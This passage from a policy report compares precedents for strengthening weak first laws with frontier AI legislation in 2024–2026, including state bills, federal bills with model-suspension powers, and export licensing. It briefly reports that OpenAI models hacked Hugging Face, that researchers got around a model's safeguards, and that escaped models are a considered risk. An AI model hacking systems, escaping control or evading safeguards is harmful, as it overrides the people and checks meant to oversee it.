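Research on climate policy offers one explanation. In a 2018 article, Michael Pahle and colleagues asked how a modest first policy can clear the way for a stricter one. They identified four kinds of obstacle: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and other countries that benefit without contributing. Their examples were Germany and California. German solar subsidies, for instance, helped make panels cheaper and created an industry that wanted to keep them.

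The Montreal Protocol weakened all four obstacles. Its limits encouraged companies to develop substitutes, which lowered the cost of further cuts and gave some producers a reason to support them. Its panels provided expertise, and its trade rules made it hard for countries outside the treaty to profit. The 1976 chemicals law did little about any of the obstacles. It left existing chemicals on the market, so their makers had a strong reason to defend them, and few companies stood to gain from a stricter law until the states intervened.

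| Feature | Ozone | Medicines | Chemicals, 1976–2016 | Gene splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to make the case | Countries that wanted to cancel a planned cut | From 1938, the company | The EPA | At first, scientists who wanted an exception |
| What prompted a review | A fixed schedule | Disasters | State laws, eventually | New evidence |
| Who could tighten the rules | Members, by vote | Congress | Congress | The NIH, for those it funded |
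| Who gained from stricter rules | Makers of substitutes | Arguably, companies with well-tested drugs | Few companies | Hardly anyone |

By this standard, some reduced versions of strict AI plans look more promising than others. A chip registry and a trained inspectorate would make later limits cheaper to enforce. The 80/20 rule would create defenders, because repealing it would take computing power away from customers used to cheaper AI. But those customers might not support a stricter rule, and might fight a halt that threatened their service. Voluntary audits create work for auditors but leave companies free to withdraw.

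A first law can also make the next step harder. Companies that have paid to comply may defend the existing rules against anything stricter, and an agency may become cautious after losing in court, as the EPA did. A fixed review date helps only if someone has the power to act on the findings. The Montreal Protocol had both scheduled reviews and a vote that could bind its members, and it was the only one of the four that grew much stricter within twenty years.

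### What a proper sample would need

These four cases were picked because they ended differently, so they cannot show how often weak first laws grow stronger. The count also depends on how long one waits. After twenty years, only the ozone treaty had become much stricter. After forty, medicines law had too, and Congress had just amended the chemicals law. Even in a random sample, one success in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

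To estimate how often weak first laws are later strengthened, to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 first laws. They should list the hazards before looking at what happened to the laws, because people remember the laws that later became important and forget the ones that stayed weak or disappeared. They should then record how strict each law was after five, ten and twenty years, without counting mere changes of wording as progress.

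That would still not show whether passing a weak law works better than holding out for a strong one, which is what a negotiator most needs to know. Researchers would also have to include places that rejected a weak law and see what laws they had ten years later. A simple comparison could mislead, because legislatures tend to pass weak laws where support for strong ones is low. American states might provide better evidence because they often consider similar bills on the same hazard. Researchers could compare states where a weak bill passed by a few votes with states where one narrowly failed.

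## What governments have kept and cut in frontier AI rules since 2024

California's governor vetoed a strong AI bill in 2024, and the state passed a much weaker one a year later. New York weakened a bill that its legislature had already approved. Illinois then required the outside audits that both states had dropped. The AI bills in Congress also grew stronger during 2026.

### California's two attempts

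SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled. They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. If a developer broke the rules and harm followed, the attorney general could sue for damages.

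In August 2024, before the final vote, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state agency and criminal penalties for false safety statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He argued that it targeted large models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, which is much the same objection that critics make to weak laws.

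Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The largest developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law does not forbid them to release anything. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluations in July 2025 but removed them from the final text. A company now has to disclose only whether it used an outside evaluator. SB 53 also omits the shutdown requirement, one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

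### New York's cuts and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
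|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Optional | Only in an early version | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
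| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Damages in suits by the state | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

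CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties implies that good compliance with these modest laws is weak evidence that companies would obey a demanding one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI met California's requirements with a minimal safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

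Illinois went further than California and New York, which had dropped their audit requirements in 2025. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The timing may have helped, since legislators passed the bill shortly after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself.

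Bullock doubts that Illinois can make the audits work. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete on leniency. The law requires them to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write any. A federal agency could set those standards and revoke bad auditors' licences. It could also do the audits itself. In comments on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

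### What the executive branch did without a new law

Mythos also prompted the White House to briefly consider reviewing the most capable models before release, but the administration settled for a voluntary version. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets companies give federal agencies early access to their models for security testing. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

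Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic that it needed export licences for Mythos and a related model, Fable, after researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Mills reports that the US government had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The order formally stopped only foreign nationals from using the models, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from public use entirely.

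Bullock, whose article first appeared in Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing regime. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the department used legally doubtful powers that Congress had not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. A later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), also describes the result as licensing in practice. It reports that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

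An administration with little interest in regulation blocked two of the world's most capable models within days. This suggests that a reduced plan can include some power to stop a model. But the power the administration used is unreliable, because companies do not know what standard they have to meet and a later president may never use it.

The executive branch has also started to demand audits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that the president announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A future administration could drop that demand as easily as the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's reporting rule.

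### Preemption as a price

AI companies would rather follow one federal rulebook than many state ones. Legislators who want federal safety rules have therefore been able to offer preemption in exchange, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same subject.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress began by proposing a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

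The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, offered new federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who said Mythos had persuaded her to act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and then every six months, and give the auditor unredacted documents. Bullock adds that CAISI, the federal testing body, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" AI development.

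It is unclear how much power the states would have lost, because the phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier preemption law and judges would have had little to guide them. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a state could still regulate how a company offered a chatbot to the public, but perhaps not if that meant changing how the company trained or tested the model. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted federal audit, transparency and incident rules that replaced only state rules on those subjects.

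The timing of preemption also matters. If it had begun when the law took effect, developers could have gone up to a year with neither state rules nor a federal audit. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute raised a similar objection to the next version in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

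That next version was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. They had spent seven weeks revising the frontier AI part of their draft, and preemption now covered only transparency, audits and incident reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, an AI policy group, found that the bill's wording would still stop states from enforcing their own transparency rules if a court struck down the federal ones. It suggests that adding one sentence would fix this.

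| Proposal | What states would lose | What they would get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Practically nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Federal audits, reporting rules and a better-funded CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal versions of those rules, and a power to suspend models |
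| Three bills, December 2026 | No law stronger than the federal one | Not applicable |

By autumn, many advocates would no longer accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory audits, and told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from the December bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

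One explanation is that the states' position improved. Illinois had shown that a state could still pass an audit requirement, and more states were considering strong bills. Another explanation is that the December sponsors are mostly Democrats, who take over Congress in January and will have less need for Republican votes in the House. A Republican president can still veto their bills, so preemption may return once a bill gets close to passing.

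### FRONTIER's power to suspend a model

The first draft had no emergency power, but the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. The criminal penalty matters because $10 million is only about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

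FRONTIER would also protect companies by replacing an unpredictable executive power with a more limited one bound by rules. Companies could get a quick hearing at which officials had to prove their case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, which might have prevented a repeat of the June export order.

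*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also describes what the sponsors left out or weakened:

- The whistleblower protections in the first draft disappeared.
- A new office in the Commerce Department would receive incident reports but could not demand documents or compel anyone to answer questions.
- The bill gave that office no money, and the secretary could dismiss its head at will.
- Only the auditors of roughly five companies would have a duty to warn the secretary of a catastrophic danger.
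- Officials could raise the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but not lower it.

The last of these is the reverse of the ratchet in the ozone treaty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years a training run just below the threshold could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing today, and its developer might have no obligations to the government under the bill.

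Still, many people who had opposed the June draft welcomed FRONTIER. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The revisions to preemption probably did more to change their minds than the power to suspend models did, because preemption had been Bullock's main reason for opposing the draft.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER.

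FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question afresh, without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

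According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an order would require a foreseeable and imminent danger that passes the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would certify themselves, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

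Hashim's most serious criticism is that the bill would block stronger laws. It would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

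An Anthropic spokesperson, by contrast, said the draft put into legal language the proposals the company had openly promoted since June, and called them "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

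Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because four months earlier the government had forced it to withdraw a model without a hearing. That explains the court's role better than it explains the ban on new standards. Congress took decades to strengthen its laws on medicines and chemicals. If it moved nearly that slowly again, a law that only Congress could strengthen would suit AI poorly. The charge is therefore fair as a criticism of the text, but the draft has not yet forestalled anything, since three stronger bills were before Congress within two months.

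### The bills of December 2026

Those three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Power to block a model | Who evaluates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | None, apart from court injunctions against violations | Licensed private auditors | FRONTIER has replaced its frontier AI provisions |
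| FRONTIER, July version | Suspension for 45 days, then 90 | Private auditors, with licensed ones for the largest companies | Introduced with three sponsors from each party, since revised |
| FRONTIER, revised | Government can block dangerous models | Private organisations | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Private organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
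| SAFE AI Act | Commerce can block a release, and can issue emergency orders almost at once | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

The MONITOR Act would turn the informal licensing of June 2026 into law. In September, Schiff (2026) had welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law to require them at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding safety standards.

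Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. States could adopt stronger rules, which is why Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

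It is also the first of these bills that could slow AI development itself. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or limit the "inputs" to development, and it could require a set level of human oversight. Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI might be able to impose something like the 80/20 rule without another vote in Congress. It could also in effect ban fully automated AI research.

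However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it at the end of June 2027, those rules would begin at the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. Until the rules began, the government would have to rely on the emergency orders.

None of these bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that are still pending when this Congress ends in early January. States may act first. On 7 December, California legislators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The second proposal revives a form of the shutdown rule in the bill Newsom vetoed two years ago.

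### The EU and the Paris Call

The European Union has relaxed its rules too, but from a stricter starting point. CSIS finds that the EU's AI Act covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market, or fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

In May 2026, European negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay did not cover the duties of frontier developers. Like most of the American states, the EU did not require outside evaluations in the text of its law.

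International declarations are weaker still. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States and China did not sign, so the declaration does little to prepare for the kind of agreement Plan A needs.

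### What survives and what falls

| Provision | In the state laws of 2025 | In 2026 | What supporters gave up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Kept | Kept almost everywhere | Very little, since companies already wrote them |
| Incident reports | Kept | Kept, with shorter deadlines in Congress | Very little |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept in California only | Kept in Illinois, dropped from FRONTIER in July | Nothing clear |
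| Outside audits or evaluations | Dropped | Law in Illinois, and in all the main federal bills | At first, preemption |
| Power to block a model | Dropped | In all three December bills | In FRONTIER, time limits and a hearing |
| Large fines and liability | Dropped | In FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act | Unsettled |
| Limits on the pace of development | Never included | In the SAFE AI Act | An 18-month delay |
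| Customer checks by compute providers | Dropped | Still missing | No one has offered a trade |

Since 2024, governments have usually kept rules that make companies publish something and cut rules that let someone stop a company. Audits fall between the two, since they require companies to give up some secrecy but do not by themselves delay a release.

Most of the 2026 column describes bills, and bills are almost always stricter than the laws that follow, as SB 1047 and RAISE were. The column therefore probably overstates what will become law. The clear change in state law is that Illinois requires audits. SB 1047 already included audits, a shutdown rule and liability in 2024, so the new ideas in the bills are approval before release, government evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development.

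Incidents explain some of this movement, but probably less than the dates suggest. On 23 July, days after the news that OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, sponsors introduced both FRONTIER and the House kill switch bill. The kill switch bill would make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But Obernolte and Trahan had already been revising FRONTIER for seven weeks, so the hack can have shaped only a little of its text. As with the medicines law of 1938, the bill was nearly ready when the incident gave people a reason to support it. The hack's influence on later drafts is clearer. Kelley reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules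 on containing models because of the hack.

None of these incidents revived SB 1047's customer checks, the part of the bill closest to a strict plan. Through those checks, cloud companies would have identified who was using large amounts of compute. The federal bills would register developers, test models and perhaps slow research, but they would not record where the chips are or check what they are doing. Even if Congress passed the strongest of these bills, it could not show China that American companies were keeping to a limit.
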